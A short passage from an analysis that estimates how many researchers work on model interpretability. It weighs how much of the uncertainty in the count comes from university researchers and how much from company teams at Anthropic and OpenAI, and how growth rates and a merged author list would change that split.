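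The claim becomes more plausible as the evidence gets older. If the outside groups grow by around 20% a year, last year's figure for them needs only a modest adjustment. Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, and nobody outside the company knows whether its interpretability team kept pace. Even if most of the uncertainty in a count came from universities when it was published, most of it could come from Anthropic two years later.

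If the count includes every university researcher who studies the insides of models, there is little basis for saying that the companies account for most of the uncertainty. Their share depends on an academic total that nobody has measured well and on a figure for OpenAI that is close to a guess. The OpenAI figure is easier to improve. If a merged author list reduced its error to around 8 people, the companies' share of the uncertainty would fall from roughly half to about a fifth.
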